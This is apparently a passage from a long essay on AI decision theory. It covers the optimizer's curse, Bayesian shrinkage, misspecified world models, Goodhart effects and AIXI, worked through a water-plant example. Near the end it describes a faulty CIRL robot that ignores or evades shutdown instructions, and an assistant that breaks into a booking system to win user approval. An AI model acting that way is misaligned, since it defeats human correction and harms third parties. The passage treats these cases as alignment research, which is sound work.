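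In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. This is true when all the estimates are equally noisy, since the top-scoring option is then still the best bet, but it isn't true in general. In *Goodness estimate biaser*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies the curse to an AI's estimates of its own plans, using an example where ten plans have low noise and ten have high noise. The highest score then probably belongs to one of the noisy plans, so the agent can end up with a worse plan as well as a wrong forecast.

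Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to treat each estimate as evidence. The decision maker starts with a prior over the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the averages of the resulting posteriors. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, the calculation is simple. For an option with estimate *v*, the corrected estimate is

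μ₀ + [s² / (s² + n²)] (v − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the prior average, s² is the variance of true values across options (the signal) and n² is the variance of the noise. With a prior average of zero, the decision maker just multiplies the estimate by signal variance over total variance.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts an example by the statistician Stephen Senn about choosing among drug compounds. The signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, so the corrected estimate for each compound is its score multiplied by 1/5. With ten compounds, the best score averages 1.54 × √5, or about 3.4, but the compound with that score is worth only about 0.7 on average, which matches the corrected estimate. The correction can change the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a well-studied compound with a noise variance of 0.25 has a multiplier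 of 0.8, so a score of 1.5 becomes 1.2. A poorly studied compound with a noise variance of 4 and a score of 4 is corrected to 0.8 and drops from first place to second.

Under the assumptions of the guarantee, the corrected estimates do not suffer from the same problem as the raw ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that they should, since the correction only produces a new batch of estimates. Another commenter quoted Smith and Winkler's answer, which is that the raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the decision maker doesn't know, while the corrected ones are unbiased given the raw estimates, which she does know when she chooses. Applying Bayes' rule again to the same evidence would count it twice.

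The same reasoning appears in statistics as a paradox due to Philip Dawid, which *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) describes for a trial of several treatments. A Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the researcher chose the treatment in advance or because it performed best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves a version of this for cases in which the true effect and the data are drawn together and the pair is then subject to selection. In its simulation of 10,000 experiments, with a prior that matched the true spread of effects, the raw estimates for selected experiments were too high, while the Bayesian estimates were right on average.

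The condition that the two are drawn together can matter when someone else selects the evidence. Suppose a supplier tests ten different chemicals and reports only the best result. If their true strengths vary independently and the agent knows how they vary, it can interpret that result as it would any other. But if the supplier tests one chemical ten times and reports only the best result, the agent must allow for the nine it did not see. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* cites work by Mandel and Rinott that makes this distinction. A planning agent that scores all its own plans usually avoids this problem because it has seen every score, but it has to be more careful with evidence that someone else has selected.

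The cross-validation post discusses another feature of the correction that at first seemed puzzling. If the prior is very wide, the multiplier is close to 1 and the Bayesian decision maker ranks options by nearly their raw scores, yet her estimates are supposed to be unbiased when the raw ones are not. If the true values really are that widely spread, the best option stands out and raw scores hardly mislead. If they are not, her prior is wrong and her estimates are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In the example of the ten compounds, a decision maker who thought the signal variance was 4 instead of 1 would use a multiplier of 1/2. She would expect about 1.7 from her chosen compound and get 0.7. Ben-Haim accepts the Bayesian correction and then asks of the distributions it needs, "where do you get these pdf's?"

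A joint prior over worlds and values partly addresses this problem. World models with much weight must fit the agent's records, so they tend to agree about familiar plans but can disagree about untried ones. When they do, the agent is most uncertain about the plans for which it has the least data, which are also the plans on which a wide search is most likely to go wrong. Designers don't have to mark these plans as risky. How well this works depends on how varied the world models are.

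### Two world models for the water plant

In the earlier version of the example, the agent's only world model gave the new dose a 0.99 chance of working. This version adds a second world model, with weight *w*, that gives the dose a 0.10 chance. In both models, Plan A, the established treatment, delivers its known results. The three value hypotheses have equal weight and are independent of the world models.

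Plan A then scores 0.667, the average of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Plan B would score 0.967 if the dose were certain to work, so its expected score is 0.967 × (0.99 − 0.89w).

| Weight on the second world model | Blended chance that the dose works | Expected score of Plan B | Choice (Plan A scores 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.957 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.901 | 0.871 | B |
| 0.30 | 0.723 | 0.699 | B |
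| 0.34 | 0.687 | 0.665 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.527 | A |

The agent switches to Plan A once *w* passes about 0.34. Changing the weights on the value hypotheses moves this threshold only between 0.33 and 0.36. A lot of doubt about the prediction can therefore make the agent switch, which doubt about values could not do. An agent that gives the second model a weight of 0.10 still doses the water, and if that model is true, it loses 0.57 compared with Plan A. By the guarantee, this is still the right policy on average if the second model is true in only one such case in ten, because the agent gains 0.29 in each of the other nine.

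Dependence between worlds and values can change a close decision. Let *w* be one third. If worlds and values are independent, Plan B scores 0.670 and narrowly beats Plan A. Now suppose the second world model is true exactly when the first value hypothesis is. The overall weights are unchanged, but Plan B now risks failure in the case where success would be worth 1.0 rather than 0.9. Its score drops to 0.660, and the agent chooses Plan A.

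The larger benefit comes from being able to learn which world model is right before acting. Suppose the plant can first try the dose in one sealed tank. Under each model, the trial has the same probability of success as the full dose, and the two outcomes are independent given the model. The agent initially gives the two models equal weight, so without a trial it would choose Plan A, with an expected value of 0.667.

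The trial succeeds with probability 0.545. Success cuts the weight on the second model from 0.50 to 0.09, which raises the chance that the full dose works to 0.91 and Plan B's score to 0.878. Failure, with probability 0.455, raises that weight to 0.99, and the agent stays with Plan A. Its expected score with the trial is

0.545 × 0.878 + 0.455 × 0.667 ≈ 0.782

The trial is therefore worth about 0.115, and the agent should run it if doing so reduces expected value by less than that. The trial also helps an agent with a weight of 0.10 on the second model, which would otherwise dose the water. Its expected value rises from 0.871 to 0.920 because a failed trial would stop it from dosing.

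The agent with only the first world model sees no value in the trial. It expects success, and even after a failed trial it would still give the full dose a 0.99 chance of working. An agent with a single world model that gives the dose a 0.545 chance of working sees no value in the trial either. It makes the blended prediction and cautiously picks Plan A, but neither success nor failure in the trial would change its estimate. The trial is useful when an agent has separate explanations that the result can tell apart.

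A joint prior can also, in principle, represent a faulty sensor. The designers could add a world model in which the chemical coats the probe, so that the tank always seems to pass. A good reading would then raise the agent's confidence in the dose less than it otherwise would, and the agent might run a second kind of test.

### Armstrong's case for putting caution into the mixture

Some people would rather have an AI follow a separate rule of caution than rely on an average over the possibilities it considers. Armstrong replies in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that any good reason for such a rule is also information the designers can include in that average. His argument concerns mixtures of utility functions, but the same reasoning applies to world models.

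He sorts the variables that people might care about into three groups. The first contains things that are valuable in proportion to their amount. The second contains things that may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. The third contains things that may be disastrous if they go negative, and suffering is his example. The agent knows how many variables in each group truly matter but not which ones. Each possible selection σ gives a value hypothesis

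U_σ = (Σ v₁) × Π H(v₂) − Σ e^(−v₃)

with the sums and the product running over the selected variables in each group. H is 0 if its variable is negative and 1 otherwise, so losing one necessary thing wipes out everything in the first bracket. The last term grows exponentially as a variable in the third group falls.

The Bayesian agent maximizes the average of U_σ over all selections. Suppose that 10 of 100 possibly necessary variables are necessary. Letting any one of the 100 go negative wipes out the first bracket in a tenth of the value hypotheses, so the agent does it only for a gain that outweighs that loss. Maximizing the average therefore makes the agent quite conservative, even without an explicit instruction to be careful.

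Armstrong compares this with an agent that maximizes the minimum of U_σ, the worst case among the hypotheses. The two behave alike for variables in the third group, up to a constant factor, but differ for those in the second. Even if only one variable in a trillion trillion is truly necessary, the worst-case agent must treat every one of them as necessary. It can also act recklessly if one of these variables is already negative, giving up almost everything in the first group for a tiny chance of bringing that variable back above zero. Taking a minimum discards the information the agent would need to weigh the sacrifice against the chance.

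He concedes that this comparison is a little unfair, since he built the average with care and then took a crude minimum of the same functions. A better minimum would need functions that reflect the likely trade-offs, and building those takes much the same work as building a good average. He therefore claims, though he says he has not fully proven it, that a Bayesian mixture can do as well as or better than any other objective that uses all our knowledge. If someone shows that the mixture has a problem, the designers should ask how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and then change the mixture to reflect their answers.

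The water plant shows how this would work for predictions. Suppose the engineers have a rule against new chemicals in the main supply, and they explain that two in five chemicals with good records in small tests have failed at full scale. The designers can then give the second world model a weight of 0.4. Plan B scores 0.613 and the agent chooses Plan A, as the rule requires. But because the agent uses the reason for the rule, it will switch to the new dose if the established treatment deteriorates until it scores only 0.5. The engineers' rule would keep the city on the failing treatment.

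Armstrong allows one practical exception. People may make mistakes by being too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, and a blunt rule might then be safer. Ideally the AI would correct for this tendency, but people may not be able to program it to do so, since they are also biased about their own biases. This seems to me the weakest part of his argument, since a reason can be good even if no one can quantify it.

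A reader raised a different objection, using the example of a driver crossing a field where an enemy has placed a limited number of landmines to make a hit as likely as possible. Averaging is enough if the driver can work out a probability for each position. If he can't, the reader argued, he must look for the worst placement from his own point of view, because that is how the enemy chose it. This resembles taking a minimum. A Bayesian can reply that the enemy's best strategy is itself a probability distribution, which can go into the prior. But several routes may look equally good against that distribution, and a driver who always breaks the tie the same way becomes predictable. The prior then has to include an enemy who anticipates the driver, which is much harder to write.

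### Missing variables and model splintering

Armstrong acknowledges that his method cannot protect a variable the mixture leaves out, as noted earlier, and that it can fail when a variable is in the wrong group. If something truly necessary is in the first group, the agent may push it below zero to get more of something else, and the true value of the first bracket then falls to zero. If something that belongs in the third group is placed in another, the loss can grow exponentially.

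Wrong numbers are less serious in his set-up. If the designers misjudge how many variables in a group matter, they rescale a penalty by a constant factor, which has little effect compared with an exponential loss. He considers this an advance because sloppiness in specifying an AI's goal usually ends badly. The tolerance doesn't fully extend to predictions. In the water plant, raising the weight on the second world model from 0.10 to 0.40 changes the choice.

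The problem of missing variables led Armstrong to the idea he calls model splintering. An agent learns its goal in terms of one model of the world, then moves to a better model in which the old terms no longer determine what the goal means. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike. A more detailed law distinguishes them by the size of their molecules, so someone giving an instruction about "gas" may now need to specify which one.

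Suppose the water-treatment agent learned what "clean" means from records in which bacteria and dissolved metals always rose and fell together. Its first world model has a single variable for contamination. The agent later discovers that bacteria and metals can vary separately, and that the new chemical kills the bacteria but leaves the metals. "Clean" could now mean few bacteria, few metals or both. The old records fit all three meanings equally well, and the agent's first value hypotheses include none of them.

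Adding a variable does not always cause this. If bacteria and metals occurred together everywhere, the three meanings would never diverge and the agent could carry on as before. Armstrong proposes that an agent should watch for cases where they diverge, and become more cautious or ask people when it finds one. The designers would then not have to fix the level of caution in advance, because it would rise when the agent's concepts broke down.

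One could describe the episode afterwards in Bayesian terms, as if the prior had contained both variables from the start. Armstrong grants this but thinks it is misleading. The hard part was noticing that a variable was missing and deciding what the goal should mean once it appeared, and a prior written without that variable doesn't help the agent do either.

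## The view that a joint prior only moves the error

The case for a joint prior depends on the prior being right. If it is wrong, the agent's error lies in its distribution over world models instead of in a single model, and the search for the best plan can exploit it just as well. Abram Demski's version of this objection, the best known, is about uncertainty over values, but most of the argument also applies to predictions, where it is harder to answer.

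### A mixture of imperfect guesses is another guess

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski starts from the intuition that if a somewhat wrong utility function is unsafe to optimize hard, it is unclear why a weighted average of several such functions should be safe. The average is itself a single, somewhat wrong function. It may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree. The prediction an agent gets by blending several world models can likewise be wrong.

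In the post, Demski gives up an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which comes from noise. A Bayesian agent with a wrong prior can make estimates that are too high year after year, even though it updates correctly on every result. Demski would therefore also ask for calibration, meaning that the agent's predictions match what it then observes, which Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee.

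People usually assume realizability, which means that at least one hypothesis the agent considers is true. This is weaker than assuming that the prior is exactly right, which few people claim. If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, they are misspecified.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, explains why realizability is hard to satisfy. Unlike a video-game player, who can hold the whole game in his head, an agent in the real world is smaller than the world it has to model. A complete model of that world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Predictions can also change what they describe. In one of the survey's examples, someone maps the final route of a road while the builders, who will see the map, intend to prove it wrong, so no map can be right. An agent that publishes forecasts of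 a city's water use could face a mild version of this problem, since people may use less water when they expect a shortage.

In a comment on Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that his own approach requires realizability but said he could guarantee it for values. He defines the right utility function as the one a procedure constructs from observations of people, given "normative assumptions" about how those observations bear on their values. If the set of candidates includes everything the procedure could produce, it includes the right one by definition. Demski was not sure about this and preferred methods that don't require realizability, partly because people do not exactly have a utility function.

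Armstrong's reply does not extend to predictions. People can decide, to some extent, what counts as their values, but they cannot decide whether a chemical corrodes pipes. Designers who list ten thousand world models may still leave out the true one, however they build the list.

Armstrong also argued that designers don't need to foresee every problem, only to define values so that the agent will recognize a problem when it meets one. But an agent that would judge corroded pipes correctly if it saw them can still fail to predict them.

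Another commenter proposed a weaker requirement. The true utility function need not be on the list, as long as every plan it would veto would also be vetoed by at least one function on the list. Similarly, an agent might manage without the true world model if each real disaster were predicted by at least one model in its prior. But an agent that maximizes expected value does not give any hypothesis a veto.

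### How false hypotheses can outvote a true one

A hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades that hypothesis's score against the others' scores, but it does not guarantee the hypothesis any share of the results. Demski's first estimate is that the true hypothesis needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration.

To see why, let each hypothesis score plans from 0 to 1, let the true one have weight *w*, and suppose that some plan scores 1 under the true hypothesis. The weighted average for that plan is at least *w*, so the average for the plan the agent chooses must also be at least *w*. The false hypotheses can contribute at most 1 − w to that average. The chosen plan's score under the true hypothesis is therefore at least

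[w − (1 − w)] / w = 2 − 1/w

A weight of 0.9 guarantees the true hypothesis a score of 0.89. A weight of 0.6 guarantees it only 0.33, and a weight of one half or less guarantees it nothing. A joint prior makes a weight above one half harder to reach. If the agent gives the true world model and the true value hypothesis independent weights of 0.7 each, the true pair has a weight of only 0.49.

This is the worst case. Hypotheses that fit the same records usually agree about a lot, and Demski expects this overlap to make it hard to fail one of them completely while satisfying the rest. But they agree most about plans that resemble the records. In the comments on the post, Demski imagines an agent that has found some familiar plans that do fairly well under every hypothesis, and that keeps searching for a higher score. There are many more unfamiliar plans, and some may score extremely well under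 most hypotheses and terribly under one. The agent will choose such a plan if its average score is high enough.

A commenter replied that if a plan rated very badly under even one plausible hypothesis, the agent would find it worthwhile to ask people about it first. Demski answered that there should be a limit to what an agent gives up for information. At some point, asking more questions no longer helps the agent tell the remaining hypotheses apart, and it then optimizes their average as hard as it can.

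Armstrong objected that the one-half estimate assumes the true utility rises roughly in line with resources. If the true utility instead falls steeply when the world loses any key variable, the agent will not sacrifice one for moderate gains elsewhere, and the loss is likely to be limited. The agent that maximized the expected minimum in his problem with 1,005 variables behaved this way. Demski agreed that the argument needs some further assumption but was reluctant to make one about resources.

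Armstrong (2019) also argues, in *When Goodharting is optimal*, that a policy that gets no reward under one hypothesis is not always a mistake. He describes a robot that gives 50.1 percent probability to a reward for each turn in a left-hand square and 49.9 percent to a reward for each turn in a right-hand square, and has no way to learn which is correct. It goes left and stays there forever. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have accepted the rule of staying in the more probable square in advance, if each reward was equally likely to turn out the more probable one, even though the result looks like a clear Goodhart failure. Moving back and forth would waste turns between the squares.

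That bargain is no longer fair if the true hypothesis tends to get the lower weight, and Armstrong thinks this is typical when an AI learns a reward function. Simple stand-ins leave out key features of what people want, so any penalty on complexity favors them over the right reward function. He concludes that people need not worry too much about Goodhart effects if the agent averages over reward functions, if these share a common scale, if the learning process accounts for diminishing returns, and if the right function is among them without an unfair penalty. He considers the last condition the hardest to ensure. It is also hard to ensure for world models, because a full account of a city's pipes is more complicated than many false accounts that fit the city's records equally well.

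### When none of the world models is true

A true hypothesis can be outvoted only if the agent has considered it. In a worse case, none of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two cases. A decision maker may be unsure which of several models is right, which the paper calls ambiguity, or may fear that none of them is right, since every model is a simplification. The paper points out that many studies of people with misspecified models still assume that these people maximize expected utility and make no allowance for that fear. Its decision rule is more cautious and also considers models outside the decision maker's list.

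A joint prior expresses ambiguity. Its weights over the listed pairs add up to 1, so it assigns zero probability to every pair being wrong.

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what Bayesian learning does in that case. For independent observations from a fixed source, and under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in predictive fit. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

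D = Σ_x q(x) ln[q(x) / p(x)]

where q(x) is the true probability of observation *x* and p(x) is the probability the hypothesis gives it. This is the average amount of log-probability the hypothesis loses per observation by not being the truth. If two hypotheses are equally close, the posterior need not settle on either.

The measure does not depend on what the agent will use the hypothesis for, so the closest hypothesis may not lead to the best decision. Suppose the staff of the water plant often make routine adjustments to the established treatment, and 90 percent of these work. The agent starts with equal weight on two world models, M and N.

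| | Chance that a routine adjustment works | Chance that the new dose works |
|---|---|---|
| World model M | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| World model N | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Neither model is true. M is exactly right about routine adjustments and disastrously wrong about the dose, while N is somewhat wrong about the adjustments and nearly right about the dose. The agent has records of 200 adjustments, of which 180 worked. These multiply the odds in favor of M by

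(0.9/0.8)^180 × (0.1/0.2)^20 ≈ 1,500

Berk's measure gives the same answer. On routine adjustments, M's divergence is zero and N's is about 0.037 per trial. Over 200 trials, N's divergence adds up to 7.3, and e^7.3 is about 1,500.

The agent now gives the dose a blended 0.949 chance of success. Using the same three value hypotheses, it rates Plan B at 0.918 and Plan A at 0.667, but Plan B's true value is 0.058. More routine records would only make the agent surer of M, and another 200 would raise the odds to more than two million to 1. To keep the agent from dosing after the first 200 records, the designers would have had to start it with odds of over 600 to 1 in favor of N, the model that fits the records worse.

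Armstrong's point about steep losses helps somewhat here. Under M, the dose has a 5 percent chance of failing, so if a failed dose scored −6 instead of 0, the agent would choose Plan A. But if the risk under M were one in a thousand, a failed dose would have to score below about −185 for the agent to choose Plan A.

If the agent doses the city and the dose fails, the odds shift toward N by a factor of 19. After three failures, the agent chooses Plan A. But the staff's routine adjustments shift the odds back toward M, and after about 65 of them the agent is ready to dose again. If the choice keeps coming up, the agent will dose the city about once for every 70 routine adjustments, indefinitely. It forgets what it learned about the dose because neither of its models can be right about both kinds of action.

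*Embedded Agency* lists such endless oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability. It also lists poor calibration, bad estimates of averages and hidden variables, and failure to identify causal structure. The contamination a probe is meant to measure is a hidden variable, so the list covers sensor errors as well as consequence errors.

The designers could add the missing world model, which gives routine adjustments a 0.90 chance and the dose a 0.06 chance, but only if they thought of it. The new model and M predict the routine records equally well, so those records would leave their relative weights where the designers set them. The agent would choose Plan A if the weights were equal, but would still dose the city if the new model started with a tenth of M's weight.

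The designers might instead reserve 5 percent of the weight for "none of these". But the agent can't compute an expected utility without a probability that the dose works if none of its models is true, and supplying one turns "none of these" into another model. If that model assigns 0.5 to every action, the 200 routine records reduce its weight relative to M by a factor of about 10^32. If it matches M on routine actions and assigns 0.5 only to unfamiliar ones, its weight rises to about 9.5 percent as N loses almost all of its weight, but the blended probability that the dose works falls only from 0.949 to 0.907.

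### When the agent underestimates its own errors

The correction for the optimizer's curse is also vulnerable to misspecification, because the agent has to know how noisy its estimates are. Suppose an agent chooses among 2,000 plans whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It scores 1,000 familiar plans exactly. Its scores for the 1,000 novel plans have errors with a standard deviation of 2, but it believes that standard deviation is 0.5.

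The scores of the novel plans have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.24. The highest of a thousand normally distributed numbers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best novel score is about 7.2. The agent corrects this by multiplying it by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and expects 5.8. The right multiplier is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the plan is worth about 1.4 on average. The agent could have chosen the best familiar plan, which it knew exactly was worth about 3.2.

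| Plans of each kind | Expected value of the top-scoring novel plan | Its actual value, on average | Value of the best familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The loss from choosing the novel plan grows as the agent searches more plans, from about 0.9 with ten of each kind to 2.7 with a million of each. With the right multiplier, the agent facing 2,000 plans would have valued the novel one at 1.4 and chosen the familiar one. The agent applied Smith and Winkler's remedy correctly and was wrong only about the size of its errors.

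A defender of the joint prior could object that the agent should notice that its estimate of the error size is wrong. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the novel scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.12, half of what it sees, and a thousand scores are more than enough to reveal the difference. An agent that started with a range of possible error sizes would therefore revise its estimate.

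This is a good reply, but the agent still has to work out why the scores vary so much. Its errors may be larger than it thought, or novel plans may differ more in true value than familiar ones do. True values with a variance of 4.75 and errors with a variance of 0.25 would produce the same distribution of scores. An agent that accepted this second explanation would use a multiplier of 0.95 and expect 6.9 from the same plan. The agent can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, so its conclusion depends on its prior.

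### Misreading what people do

A mistaken model can also distort the agent's beliefs about values. An agent that learns values from people's behavior needs a model of how people act on their values, and if that model is wrong, the agent can infer the wrong values from what they do.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a simple example. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximize a person's reward, which it doesn't know and has to learn about from the person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that such a robot has a reason to accept correction, even an instruction to shut down, when it can learn something about the person's values from the instruction. Carey asks what happens when the robot's program contains an error.

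The robot can take a safe path, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, and the robot infers the value from the path the person recommends. In one case out of ten, however, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot thinks the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the person recommends and whatever it believes about the person. With a correct program, the person could get 1.5 on average. The possible error lowers this average to about −1.05, because the person loses 50 in one case out of twenty.

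A shutdown button on the risky path does not help if the robot decides whether to obey, since the faulty robot expects to lose reward by shutting down. If its designers hard-code it to obey the button, the person can again get a positive average of 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can find a way around the button. The earlier theorems assume that the robot reaches the correct posterior about the person's reward, so they do not cover these cases. Carey points out that the faulty robot's posterior will not converge to the truth.

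A prior that gives some probability to both versions of the reward would solve this particular problem. The risky path is always better under the faulty version, so a recommendation to take the safe path would be strong evidence for the correct version. But designers who knew about the sign error would fix it instead.

Carey's other example involves an error in the world model. Suppose the robot follows orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them, and will act on its own judgment only if the predictions are accurate. At each step the person chooses a better action over a worse one. The robot's model treats the two as a single action, and whenever the robot takes that action itself, it performs the worse one. The model predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial, so the robot takes over and repeats the worse action forever. If the better action is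 to shut down, the robot can ignore shutdown instructions permanently. As in Berk's result, a good fit to past observations does not guarantee good decisions.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much error inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm infers a reward function from behavior, so it must assume a rule connecting the two. One common rule is that people always act optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose an action *a* with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward they can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably they choose well. Skalse and Abate suppose the algorithm has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behavior under the assumed rule. They ask whether this reward function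 has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

The assumption that people behave optimally fails under any misspecification. Assuming Boltzmann rationality still leads to the correct best policies if people take every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. But it leads to the correct ranking of all policies only if the sole mistake is in β. A third common assumption, that people maximize a mixture of reward and randomness, preserves the ranking only if the sole mistake is in the weight on randomness.

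The result about world models matters most here. For nearly all natural rules of behavior, an algorithm with the wrong transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads to each outcome) isn't guaranteed to learn a reward function with the right best policies. The same is true if it is wrong about how much people discount the future. So an error in the world model can affect the agent both when it predicts the results of its own plans and when it interprets what people do.

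In the water plant example, an experienced operator cares only about clean water and refuses to use the new dose because she knows it works one time in ten. The agent thinks it works 99 times in 100 and assumes she thinks so too. It considers two hypotheses about her values. Under the first, she cares about clean water and scores the established treatment at 0.7, a successful dose at 1 and a failed one at 0. Under the second, she dislikes new chemicals and scores any plan that uses one at 0.2 and the established treatment at 0.7. If the agent assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, it gives a refusal a 5 percent chance under the first hypothesis and a 99 percent chance under the second. One refusal shifts the odds by 19 to 1 toward the false hypothesis, and three shift them by about 6,900 to 1. If the agent predicted the dose's success rate correctly, her refusals would be almost no evidence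 about which hypothesis is true.

The agent will probably leave the dose alone after this, which is the right decision. But it will also reject a different chemical that works well, because it believes the operator would object. A joint prior could prevent this mistake if it included a world model in which the dose usually fails and she knows this. Her refusals would then also be evidence for that model.

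The proofs are limited because they require exactly the same best policies or exactly the same ranking, and the counterexamples may disappear if the true reward function belongs to a restricted class. Skalse and Abate expect that an algorithm with a nearly correct world model would reach nearly correct conclusions, but they leave this for later work. They followed up the question of degree in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats misspecification together with the related problem that several reward functions can explain the same behavior.

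The problem also affects systems that learn from people's ratings. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. The user has made a sensor error, and an assistant that treats the rating as informed approval will learn that people want such break-ins.

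Dragan recommends keeping a full distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. The distribution helps when the ratings leave a question open, for example when people have approved of a little persuasion and nobody has tested whether they would accept a lot. But she says it does not handle systematically biased feedback, which will still lead to badly wrong conclusions. She also thinks current AI models often know what people would object to, and that the difficulty is making this knowledge part of what the system optimizes.

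### A prior over every computable world

A defender of the joint prior can try to restore realizability by using the Solomonoff prior, which covers every world that a computer program could simulate. One way to define this prior is as the distribution of a universal computer's output when it is fed random bits, so that a program of *k* bits gets a weight of about 2^(−k). AIXI, an idealized agent due to Marcus Hutter, uses this prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. If the real world is computable, AIXI's prior includes it.

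This helps with prediction. Suppose an agent gives some predictor a prior weight of *w*, and loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. The agent's total loss can never exceed that predictor's by more than ln(1/*w*), no matter how many predictions they make. *Embedded Agency* points out that this holds even if the world is not computable. AIXI's predictions will do nearly as well in the long run as those of any computable method.

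The bound is much less reassuring for decisions. For a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to write down, ln(1/w) is about 693. If the agent thinks a dose is 94.9 percent likely to work and it fails, the agent's loss is about 3. The bound therefore allows more than 200 surprises of that size, and a single one could be a disaster. The bound also covers only what the agent observes, so it does not limit the agent's errors about actions it has never taken.

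The true world can also be on the list but have too little weight. Suppose M follows from one simple rule, and the true world follows the same rule except that high doses fail. If the exception takes 10 extra bits to state, the true model starts with about a thousandth of M's weight, and routine records never change that ratio. If these were the only two models, the agent would dose the city even if the exception took only 2 bits. A universal prior also contains many other programs in which the dose fails for other reasons, and their combined weight might be enough to stop the agent, but this isn't guaranteed. This is Armstrong's worry about complexity penalties, applied to world models.

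Results about AIXI's actions need stronger assumptions than results about its predictions. If the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward, but *Embedded Agency* calls this fairly trivial because it follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. In any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to random numbers, the agent eventually does as well as possible if it somewhat randomizes its actions, but this result doesn't limit the damage before then. Both results assume realizability.

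AIXI also cannot exist inside a computable world, because no computer can carry out its calculations. A world that contained AIXI would not be computable either, so it would not be on AIXI's own list. Theorists have partly repaired this with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that let such agents include one another in their priors, but no one can build those either. *Embedded Agency* accepts that a theory can be useful even if nobody can run it, but objects that AIXI defines rational behavior only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

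Carey argues that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible value functions is intractable, so designers will use many heuristics and shortcuts. The theorems about correction apply only if these shortcuts are free of bugs and misunderstandings and let the agent learn every important parameter in any situation where its values might turn out to be wrong. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small module whose code people can verify and still works when the prior is wrong.

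## The view that the agent should not maximize expected value

An agent that maximizes expected value averages over the world models it has, so it cannot act on a suspicion that all of them are wrong. Several proposed rules replace the average with something more cautious. Each has a guarantee and requires someone to choose a new number, set or distribution.

### Penalizing distance from the models

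The rule that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose starts from a set Q of "structured" models, which the decision maker has substantive reasons to consider, such as a scientific theory. Every other probability distribution is an "unstructured" model. No theory supports it, but it might still be the truth. The decision maker rates an action *a* by

V(a) = min_p { E_p[u(a)] + min_(q∈Q) c(p,q) }

where *p* ranges over all distributions, E_p[u(a)] is the action's expected utility under *p*, and c(p,q) is a distance that is zero only when *p* and *q* are the same. It is as if an opponent picked the distribution that makes the action look worst, but had to pay for moving away from the nearest structured model.

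The most tractable version uses λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the measure in Berk's result) as the distance. The rule then becomes

V(a) = min_(q∈Q) −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(a)/λ)]

A small λ puts only a small penalty on departures from the structured models, so it represents a strong fear of misspecification. As λ grows without limit, V(a) approaches the lowest expected utility that any structured model assigns to the action. If there is only one structured model, that limit is ordinary expected utility.

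By the definition of V(a), the action's true expected utility is at least V(a) − λD, where D is the divergence of the true distribution *p** from the nearest structured model. If the truth includes an outcome that every structured model rules out, D is infinite and this guarantee no longer gives a lower bound. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also prove that if an action is best by this rule, no other action beats it by a fixed margin under every structured model, when each model's rating includes its own allowance for misspecification.

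Take the water-treatment agent with its first value hypothesis and its single wrong world model, which gives the new dose a 0.99 chance of working. Plan A, the established treatment, is certain to deliver 0.7, so it scores 0.7 at any λ. Plan B, the new dose, is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, so

V(B) = −λ ln(0.99 e^(−1/λ) + 0.01)

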